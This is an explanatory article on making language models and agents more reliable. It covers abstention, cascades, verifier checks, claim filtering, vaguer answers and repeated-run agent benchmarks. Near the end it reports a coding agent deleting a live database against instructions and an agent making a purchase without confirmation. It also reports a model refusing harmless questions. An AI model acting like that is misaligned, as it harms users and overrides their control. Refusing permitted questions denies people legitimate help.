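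Training can reverse the tendency to keep reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping once they had worked out whether information was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, needed only one training question, which was about the price of a payphone call and omitted the initial rate. They trained Qwen3 models to respond to it as the models would if given a two-sentence instruction to abstain on unanswerable questions. The table compares the results for the 4-billion-parameter model with those from simply adding the instruction.

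| Qwen3-4B | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions | Reasoning tokens per unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 47.0% | 90.6% | 4,524 |
| Two-sentence instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 1,647 |
| Ten training steps on one question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 2,117 |

The payphone question may have been a lucky choice. Li and Gu's selection method had ranked four other questions higher, but training on those gave overall scores of 81.7% to 83.9%. The payphone question gave 86.6%, and the instruction alone gave 81.9%. The instruction takes a minute to add and saves nearly 2,900 tokens on each unanswerable question, so it makes sense to try it first.

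### Cascades

A cascade saves compute by sending each question to a small model first and using a larger one only if the small model is unsure. Usually only the last model can abstain, so the system runs every model before abstaining. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) sets two confidence thresholds for every model before the last, so that earlier models can abstain too. With thresholds of 20% and 80%, for example, a model answers if its confidence is above 80%, passes the question on if it is between 20% and 80%, and abstains for the whole cascade if it is below 20%.

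Early abstention works because questions that are hard for large models tend to be hard for small ones too. In an illustrative calculation, the largest model would abstain on 30% of questions. The smaller models predict a fifth of those abstentions, and four out of five of their predictions are right. The cascade then stops early on 7.5% of all questions, including 1.5% that the largest model would have answered. If stopping early uses a tenth as much compute as running the full cascade, total compute falls by 6.75% and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

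Zellinger and colleagues choose the thresholds by minimizing a combined loss that adds penalties for compute and for each abstention to the error rate. An abstention penalty of 1/(1 + λ) matches the λ rule. Compared with abstaining only at the last model, early abstention cut cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average across six benchmarks, but raised the abstention rate by 4.1%. The combined loss fell by only 2.2% on average, and results on individual benchmarks ranged from 2% worse to 7.3% better.

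Early abstention saves the most when the next model is much more expensive. In a cascade from Llama's 1-billion-parameter model to its 405-billion-parameter one, it reduced the loss by 12% on school mathematics and 24% on summarization. In a cascade from the 1-billion to the 3-billion model, the loss changed by less than 2% on every benchmark. One pair of Qwen models did 12% worse on school mathematics with early abstention. The researchers set the thresholds with only about 300 examples, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

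Early abstention is risky when the larger model knows far more than the smaller one. For example, LFM3-1.7B abstains on many AA-Omniscience questions. If the process ended there, the user would lose most of the right answers that Claude Fable 5.2 could give.

Mohamadi and colleagues build cascades from models of the same size that differ in caution. Their training method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the λ score as the reward. They trained separate copies of a model with λ set to 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0, because how often a single copy abstained varied only about a quarter as much when λ was given in its prompt. Each question goes first to the most cautious copy, and moves on to another if that copy abstains. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the cascade got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, with an average of 2.2 calls per question.

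They also tested Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The table adds scores at λ = 3.

| System | Calls per question | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained with λ = 0 | 1 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 54 |
| Copy trained with λ = 1 | 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 69 |
| Copy trained with λ = 10 | 1 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 55 |
| Cascade without the λ = 0 copy | 1.53 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 68 |
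| Full cascade | 1.58 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 60 |
| Majority vote of 16 samples, λ = 0 copy | 16 | 91.1% | about 9% | about 64 |

The full cascade comes close to the 16-sample vote with a tenth as many calls, which makes it attractive when the system has to answer nearly everything. But the copy trained with λ = 1 is almost as good as the four-model cascade and makes only one call, so much of the reliability benefit comes from training one suitably cautious model. The cascade adds about 0.9 right answers and 0.6 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is worth considering only if λ is below about 1.5, even before counting the extra calls and the space a phone would need to store several copies.

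Mohamadi and colleagues also respond to an abstention by asking the same model again. Sampling is random, so a later attempt may find a solution. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the λ = 1 copy's right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut its abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remaining share, mostly wrong answers, rose from 3% to 7%. Asking again added about 15 right answers and 4 wrong ones per 100 puzzles, which is worthwhile if λ is below about 3.75 and the extra calls use little compute.

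This method stops at the first answer, so each extra attempt makes it more likely that the model will guess when it should abstain. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and on each attempt it has a 90% chance of abstaining and a 10% chance of guessing. After 16 attempts, the chance that it has guessed at least once is 81%. A designer with a high λ should allow few attempts or require two answers to agree.

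### Having a second model challenge the answer

A system can also use extra compute to question an answer. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) have one model, the prover, choose an answer and support it with three to five claims that can be checked separately. A second model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. The system gives the answer only if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover hasn't changed its answer.

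The method was tested on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The table compares the method with taking eight samples from Sonnet 4.6 and answering only if all eight agree.

| Method | Calls per question | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
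| One call in which Sonnet plays both roles | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 53 | 10 |
| Prover and verifier | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 65 | 12 |
| The same, with at least one challenge | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 58 | 7 |
| Eight samples, all agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 66 | 6 |

Sedoc and colleagues describe the method as comparable to eight samples at a fraction of the cost. The three-call version gives almost as many right answers but twice as many wrong ones. Moving from three calls to eight takes 500 extra calls per 100 questions, adds 1 right answer and avoids 6 wrong ones. With a λ of 1, this is worthwhile only if a call costs less than about 1.4% of the value of a right answer. With a λ of 9, the limit is about 11%. (Counting calls slightly understates the saving, because some of the three go to the cheaper Haiku.)

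The two methods catch different errors, so a designer can combine them. All eight samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and the prover–verifier method withheld 8 of those. Giving only answers that pass both methods raised selective accuracy to 96.3% and lowered coverage to 54%. Compared with the eight samples alone, the combination withheld 27 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above about 3.4. It takes about 11 calls per question.

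Filtering answers with a verifier that lacks the relevant knowledge can lower their accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet's answers were right 15.2% of the time when Haiku accepted them without changes and 22.3% of the time otherwise. With stronger models, GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, accepted answers were right 59.0% of the time and the rest 31.0%. Even these accepted answers score better than abstaining only if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one, is below about 1.4.

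Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a designer without an answer key can use this reversal to tell when questions are too hard for the verifier. But finding the reversal requires graded questions, because the designer has to compare the accuracy of accepted and rejected answers.

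## Giving a shorter or less specific answer instead of none

A system that is unsure of part of a long answer can still give the rest. Suppose someone asks for a short biography of a minor novelist, and the system is sure of her nationality and best-known book but unsure of her birth date. It could leave out the date, say only that she was born in the 1890s, or write "birth date uncertain". If two novelists share the name, it could ask which one the user means.

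### How errors add up in a long text

If the biography makes 20 independent claims, ten of them 99% likely to be right and ten 91% likely, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.91¹⁰, or 35%. Removing the ten less likely claims raises the chance of an error-free text to 90% but halves the content.

Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how much damage one error does. If each wrong claim does separate harm, dropping the less certain half loses 9.1 right claims on average and avoids 0.9 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if λ, the harm of a wrong claim relative to the value of a right one, is above about 10. But in a sworn statement, one error might make the whole text worthless. If an error-free text earns one point per claim and any other text earns nothing, the full version earns 7 points on average and the short one earns 9.

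Real claims are often linked. A model that has confused two novelists may get all ten of the less certain claims wrong. If those ten are always right or wrong together, the full text has no errors 82% of the time, so cutting them improves reliability much less than it would if the errors were independent.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

To grade a long answer, researchers usually have a language model split it into short claims and check each one against a source such as Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that the source supports. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that an answer containing a single safe fact gets a perfect score, so a second measure has to count what the answer covers. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the usual definitions. If the source supports S of an answer's n claims,

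precision = S/n

recall = min(S/K, 1)

The F1@K score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where K is the number of correct claims a reader is assumed to want. Evaluators have to choose K because, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes, they can rarely list every claim that an ideal answer should include.

The choice of K can decide which answer wins. On average, the 20-claim biography has 19 right claims and the ten-claim version has 9.9:

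| | Precision | F1 with K = 10 | F1 with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| The ten surer claims | 99% | 99% | 66% |

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and instead reports precision, the number of supported claims, and helpfulness separately. *Beyond Precision* (2026) lists relevant facts from documents retrieved for the question and counts how many the answer includes.

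### Deleting claims until an error target is met

Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, deletes the least certain claims from an answer. Unlike the earlier guarantee for whole-answer thresholds, its guarantee covers every claim that remains. With a target of 80%, at least 80% of the filtered answers should contain no false claims. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, describe a procedure that works like this:

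1. Grade the claims in a sample of answers, say 99, and get a confidence score for each claim.
2. For each answer, note the score of its most confident false claim. Any threshold above that score would remove all the answer's errors. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value.
3. Sort the 99 values from lowest to highest and use the 80th as the threshold.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below the threshold.

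If new answers come from the same source as the sample, a new answer's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. In 80 of those places, its value is below the threshold and the filter removes every error.

An 80% chance that every claim is right is hard to achieve in a long answer. If the answer makes 20 independent claims, each must be 98.9% likely to be right, or 99.7% to meet the 95% target in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). With only four claims, 94.6% each is enough for the 80% target.

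The filter therefore deletes many claims, including correct ones. In tests by Rubashevskii and colleagues with an 80% target, it left an average of 3.7 claims per answer from Mistral 7B and 4.6 from Gemma 3 12B, and deleted more than 80% of each model's correct claims. The paper's figures imply that Mistral's answers originally had about 23 claims, 4 of them false. The filter thus deleted roughly 16 correct claims to remove 4 false ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 4.

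A single threshold also leaves answers more reliable on some topics than others. Gemma's filtered answers were error-free 88% of the time for movies but only 65% for artworks. The researchers then trained a small model to predict from each question how strict the threshold should be. This brought the error-free rate for all eight topics to between 78% and 81% without deleting more claims overall.

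Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, point out that the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual, so a filter can meet a strict target by deleting everything. They also found that the guarantee fails when new questions differ from the graded sample. Small models built to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as larger language models with less than a hundredth of the computation, which helps systems with little compute.

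Deleting claims works better for lists of facts than for arguments, because removing one step of a proof can leave the next step without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### Making a claim less specific

In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Removing "very first" would have made the claim true. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses this example to argue for making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. In the paper's method, a model rates its confidence in each claim and writes increasingly vague versions of the doubtful ones. The system keeps the most specific version that clears a confidence threshold, or deletes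 the claim if none does.

To measure how much information survives, they count how many people or things a claim could describe:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim)/log(number in total)

Of the 12.35 million people in the database Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39 for informativeness. "Born in England" scores 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 72% of the information.

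Across five models, making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them lowered the area under the risk–coverage curve by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for a set of questions on many subjects. For GPT-5.2's biographies, the reduction was 36%. Most of this benefit doesn't depend on the series of versions, because letting the model freely rewrite each doubtful claim came within about 8% on average.

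*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts. It scored a precise correct claim as 1, a vaguer correct claim as 0.6, and a wrong claim as −1. The table gives results per 100 original claims.

| What the system does when in doubt | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.3 | 7.7 | 84.6 |
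| Withholds the whole answer | 61.8 | 1.1 | 60.7 |
| Deletes the claim | 91.3 | 1.1 | 90.2 |
| Makes the claim vaguer, or deletes it | 93.4 | 1.3 | 91.3 |

Withholding whole answers lost about 30 more correct claims than deleting individual claims and avoided almost no extra errors. The advantage of making claims vaguer over deleting them is much smaller. The figures imply that the system made only about 260 of the 11,705 claims vaguer, and deletion scores higher when λ is above about 9. The researchers chose the value of 0.6 themselves.

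### How specific to be

The right level of detail depends on λ. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) scores a correct date by how much it narrows down a 1,000-year period, on a logarithmic scale. An exact day scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. The table uses these scores and invented probabilities for the novelist's birth date.

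| Answer | Chance of being right | Value if right | Expected score, λ = 1 | Expected score, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1894 | 30% | 1 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 1894 | 60% | 0.54 | −0.08 | −3.28 |
| The 1890s | 95% | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.11 |
| The nineteenth century | 99% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best answer is the decade when λ is 1 and the century when λ is 9. A vague answer earns less than a precise one when it is right, so it must be more likely to be right to be better than no answer. For an answer worth g, that probability must exceed λ/(g + λ). When λ is 1, the threshold is 50% for an exact day, 74% for a decade and 85% for a century.

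### Training a model to choose the level of detail

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) showed that fine-tuning can teach a model to be less specific when it is unsure. In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh tried a version that uses the model's own answers. They asked each model when and where famous people were born and died, repeating each question 20 times, and trained it to give the most specific answer that at least 16 of the 20 replies supported. If the replies gave different days in 1879, the model learned to answer "1879". If they shared nothing even at the broadest level, it learned to say "I don't know".

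They added a few dozen questions of other kinds, such as who founded a company. The training answer for each was the most specific one that the model could reliably pick out from 20 wrong alternatives, as long as it could also do so for every broader answer.

With wrong answers scored at −1, training raised the average score on dates for all four models: from −0.74 to 0.03 for LFM2.5-1.2B, from −0.24 to 0.30 for Ministral 3 3B, from 0.20 to 0.38 for Qwen3.5-9B and from −0.03 to 0.16 for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers also tried a cruder method, shortening every date to one fixed level of precision that they chose with hindsight. This did about as well as training for LFM, worse for Ministral (0.15) and Qwen (0.29), and better for Gemma (0.30).

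The next test used questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, none of which had appeared in training. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right and more informative than a generic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 7 → 38 | 93 → 48 | 0 → 13 | 7 → 33 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 12 → 36 | 88 → 58 | 0 → 5 | 12 → 34 |
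| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 → 53 | 79 → 44 | 1 → 3 | 20 → 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 → 36 | 24 → 61 | 51 → 3 | 25 → 32 |

The three smaller models gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemma gave about 11 more right answers per 100 questions but 37 more wrong ones, which is an improvement only if λ is below about 0.3. Before training it had declined half the questions, and afterwards it answered nearly all of them.

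Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring only 80% agreement encouraged Gemma to answer too readily, but they didn't retrain it with a stricter rule. The training data may also have contributed. Gemma's replies about famous people usually agreed, so only 105 of its 4,339 training questions about them had "I don't know" as the answer, compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM. Gemma was therefore trained on few examples of abstaining before it was asked about more obscure subjects. Some training answers were also false because all the replies repeated the same error. For example, all 20 of Gemma's replies supported 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year, but he was born in 1893.

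### True but useless answers

Vague answers can be true but uninformative. To test for this, Ellinger and Groh compared the models' answers with generic ones such as "written by an author" or "married to someone". The last column of the table counts only right answers that were more specific than these. All four models improved on this measure too, so the extra right answers weren't all generic. But more than a third of the trained Qwen's right answers were no more specific than the generic ones, and counting only the more specific answers reduces its gain from 33 points to 13.

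A formula for information can give too much credit to a vague answer. Asked where Xi Jinping was born, the trained Qwen answered "the People's Republic of China". The scale for places gives a correct country 0.51 points because it assumes the user has no idea which of 1,092 cities around the world is the right one. Someone asking about China's leader almost certainly wants a more specific answer. The researchers acknowledge that their scale ignores such differences in context.

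Other studies measure usefulness more directly. Chen and colleagues check whether a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. Goren and colleagues had people and language models compare the vaguer texts with the originals. The judges generally preferred the vaguer texts, though the strength of that preference depended on which model wrote them.

### Marking the gaps

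A partial answer can also show where the model's knowledge ends. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) trains a model on its own answers after removing the mistakes. The method deletes each false statement from a biography. In a mathematical solution, where each step depends on the one before, it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here".

A version of Llama3-70B trained this way for biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming got 87% of its statements and steps right, compared with 51% after ordinary training. Its answers contained on average 25% of what a complete answer needed, about half as much as after ordinary training. It lost roughly one right statement or step for every two wrong ones it avoided, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.5.

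GPT-5, acting as judge, compared a less cautious version of the trained model with the original model. It preferred the trained model's biographies 66% of the time, but its answers in the other three subjects only 42–45% of the time. A biography can still be useful with a fact missing, while a solution that stops halfway may have no answer. Another version keeps the doubtful parts and labels them "Uncertain", so a programmer can check those lines instead of writing them from scratch, but this only helps if readers notice the labels.

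### Asking the user a question

Sometimes the model doesn't know what the user meant. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. If the model knows all three casts, the earlier rule for when to search applies with q = 1, because the user's reply would settle the answer. With λ at 1 and a 60% chance of guessing the intended film, asking is worthwhile if it inconveniences the user by less than 0.8 points. At a 95% chance, the inconvenience has to be below 0.1 points. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) likewise argues that a system should ask only when the reply would change the result.

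Models tend to ask for clarification too rarely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. But when given only the question, they typically answered it more than 95% of the time, and even the models most inclined to ask did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant text from Wikipedia made them ask even less often. The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous.

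In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask clarifying questions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. A separate reward teaches the model when to ask, based on whether the request was ambiguous.

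A system can also state an assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts this separately from asking for clarification and from failing to notice the ambiguity. If a user asks who played Annie, the reply "In the 1982 film, Annie was played by Aileen Quinn" answers the most likely question without making the user wait, and a user who meant the 2014 film can see that the answer does not apply.

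## Agents that must succeed every time

An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent acts on its own mistakes. If it misreads a booking number early on, it may later cancel the wrong flight.

### How errors multiply

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 50 steps without an error only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step the figure is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. These figures assume that errors are independent, that any error ruins the task, and that nobody catches them. If the first agent notices and repairs three out of four errors, uncaught errors fall from 2% to 0.5% of steps, and it completes 78% of tasks instead of 36%.

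The λ rule therefore limits the length of the tasks an agent should accept. With λ at 3, the agent should try only tasks it has more than a 75% chance of completing. If each step has a 98% chance of success, a task can have at most 14 steps.

| Chance of getting a step right | Longest task, λ = 1 | Longest task, λ = 3 | Longest task, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 steps | 14 steps | 5 steps |
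| 99% | 68 steps | 28 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 287 steps | 105 steps |

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe what happens when an agent repeats a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a single run succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Testers calculate these for each task and then average over the tasks. The order matters because two agents can both succeed 60% of the time even though one always solves the same 60% of tasks and the other has a 60% chance on every task.

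| | Average success | Pass@10 | Pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task 60% of the time | 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |

A tester who runs each task once can't tell these agents apart. But the first agent always fails the same tasks, so its operator can learn which ones they are and stop sending them. The agent then handles the remaining 60% without errors. The second fails 40% of the time on every task, so choosing tasks carefully doesn't lower its error rate. The second agent is better only if something can recognise a successful run and failed runs do no harm, as when automatic tests check a program before anyone uses it.

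Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 120 groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. A few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails one time in ten still has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row.

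Real agents fall between the two extremes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested Agent S3, a program that lets a language model operate a desktop computer, on the OSWorld set of computer tasks. With GPT-5 as the model, the agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) but only about 36% every time (pass^10). It therefore solved about 42% on some runs only, and never solved the remaining 22%.

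Single runs misclassify many tasks in that last group. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks from published test results and found that tasks recorded as successes tended to score lower when repeated, while those recorded as failures tended to score higher. These changes cancelled out, so average scores barely moved. A leaderboard can therefore show an accurate success rate for an agent while misidentifying which tasks it can do. In one set of 87 tasks, 24 succeeded at least once in five repeats, but only 12 succeeded every time.

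A large gap between an agent's success rate on a single run and its chance of succeeding at least once in k runs (pass@k) shows that it can find solutions it doesn't find consistently. Training might make those solutions more common, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what training will achieve.

### The Princeton study

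*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench's 50 airline tasks simulate customers who want an airline to change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of these because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

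They ran every task five times. They also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups from the results.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same types of action; same order of actions; same use of time and money |
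| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool faults; after format changes; after rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety, because a rare disaster would barely change an average.

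For outcome consistency, each task scores

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Suppose an agent approves the same refund request in three of five runs. If approval is correct, p̂ is 0.6 and the task scores only 0.04. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and five successes score 1. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures whether the agent behaves the same way, not whether it succeeds.

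Overall reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists 12 agents whose accuracy ranges from 20% to 75%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.70 to 0.82. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because most models already handled tool faults and format changes well, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. But reliability gains were small on GAIA even among the latest models, and moderate on τ-bench, where tasks are more structured.

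Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent needs good discrimination to choose which tasks to hand back, and better calibration alone doesn't provide it.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Part of this result may also come from the formula, which counts repeated failure as consistency. Over five runs, an agent with a 20% chance of success on every task would average 0.49, while one with a 50% chance would average 0.20. On GAIA, the agent with 20% accuracy scored 0.72 for outcome consistency, and the most accurate agent scored 0.64.

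*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It measured repeated success on 467 tasks that require long chains of software calls. When the requirement rose from succeeding in one run to succeeding in five in a row, the success rate fell by 26.3 percentage points for the small gpt-5.4-mini, but by only 1.8 to 3.8 points for the strongest models. The tasks differ from Princeton's, but an operator who needs an agent to succeed, rather than just behave predictably, should give more weight to pass^k.

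The study also found that agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Some models handled broken tools well but lost accuracy when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

Its evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. With 26 airline tasks, a single task changes accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers turned off randomness in how models choose words, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

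### Newer models

Newer agents still have much lower success rates when they must succeed on every run of a task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a simulated workplace with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's IT support and a consulting firm's internal support. They ran each task 20 times and checked whether the agent had left the right records in the database. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each of its auditing tasks eight times. The table gives results from both.

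| Test and model | One run | Every run |
|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox, 20 runs: Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Thinkingbox, 20 runs: Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Thinkingbox, 20 runs: Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Auditing, 8 runs: Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Auditing, 8 runs: Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| Auditing, 8 runs: GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Auditing, 8 runs: GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
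| Auditing, 8 runs: Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 look equally good on a single run of the auditing tasks, but GLM-5.2 gets some of the tasks right every time, and Kimi K3 doesn't do this for any of them. An operator could build a narrow service that uses GLM-5.2 for only those tasks, but would need to check Kimi K3's work on every auditing task.

The same gap appears even on single questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but passed only 86% of families on average.

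A small gap in single-answer accuracy became a large gap in the share of families passed. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and passed 92.4% of families, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% right and passed 63.0%. Opus 5.5 refused harmless questions on 1.6% of runs, which lowered its family pass rate by 4.4 points. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70% of families. It did better because it kept failing the same few questions, and an operator can find and avoid repeated errors more easily than random ones.

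More reasoning made models more consistent on some kinds of question. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the mathematical and rule-following families at its higher reasoning setting, up from 55.1% at the low setting, but its pass rate on questions about images rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well overall at its low setting as at its highest, with less than a tenth of the reasoning tokens, so a low setting is worth testing before paying for a higher one.

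These failure rates are higher than a user would see on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test group got wrong. People weren't perfectly consistent either. Four people answered one question from each family, and all four were right on only 63% of these questions, although the researchers didn't ask the same person twice.

### Why the same task fails on a second run

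Random word choice explains only part of the variation. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three small models, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. An agent that follows the same path every time can also fail when its surroundings change. Cosmetic changes to the computer screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

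Agents also choose different plans on different runs, some riskier than others. The researchers wrote a plan for each task from the agent's earlier successes and failures, then revised it after more runs. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% over two rounds, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The method relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, so an operator who reuses plans would need a dependable way to judge that.

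### Accepting fewer kinds of task

An operator can raise reliability by giving the agent only the work it does well. Thinkingbox didn't test this directly, but its results by type of work let us estimate the effect. The table applies the λ score to Claude Opus 5.

| Type of work | Success on one run | Score per 100 tasks, λ = 1 | Score per 100 tasks, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.7% | 61 | 23 |
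| Bank IT support | 70.6% | 41 | −18 |
| Consulting support | 66.2% | 32 | −35 |
| Car insurance | 65.8% | 32 | −37 |
| Travel | 50.0% | 0 | −100 |

With λ at 1, the agent should take all tasks except travel, where it breaks even. With λ at 3, it should take only retail tasks and hand back the other 409 of the 507. Even retail is uncertain, because its measured success rate has a standard error of 3.7 points and the true rate could be below the 75% threshold. The operator also has to choose the scope again for each model. For example, Kimi-K3 succeeded at 82% of retail tasks but only 41% of bank tasks.

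The agent could keep more of the work if the operator divided it more finely than by department. Claude Opus 5 passed 47.5% of all tasks every time in 20 runs, while retail makes up only 19% of the tasks. If the operator could identify those dependable tasks in advance, the agent could handle nearly half the workload with very few failures. To find them, the operator would need to test each kind of request repeatedly, such as address changes and partial refunds, instead of relying on one average for the whole department.

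### Checking before a step that can't be undone

Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation. On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. These actions are all hard or impossible to reverse, so the best time to check them is just before the agent takes them.

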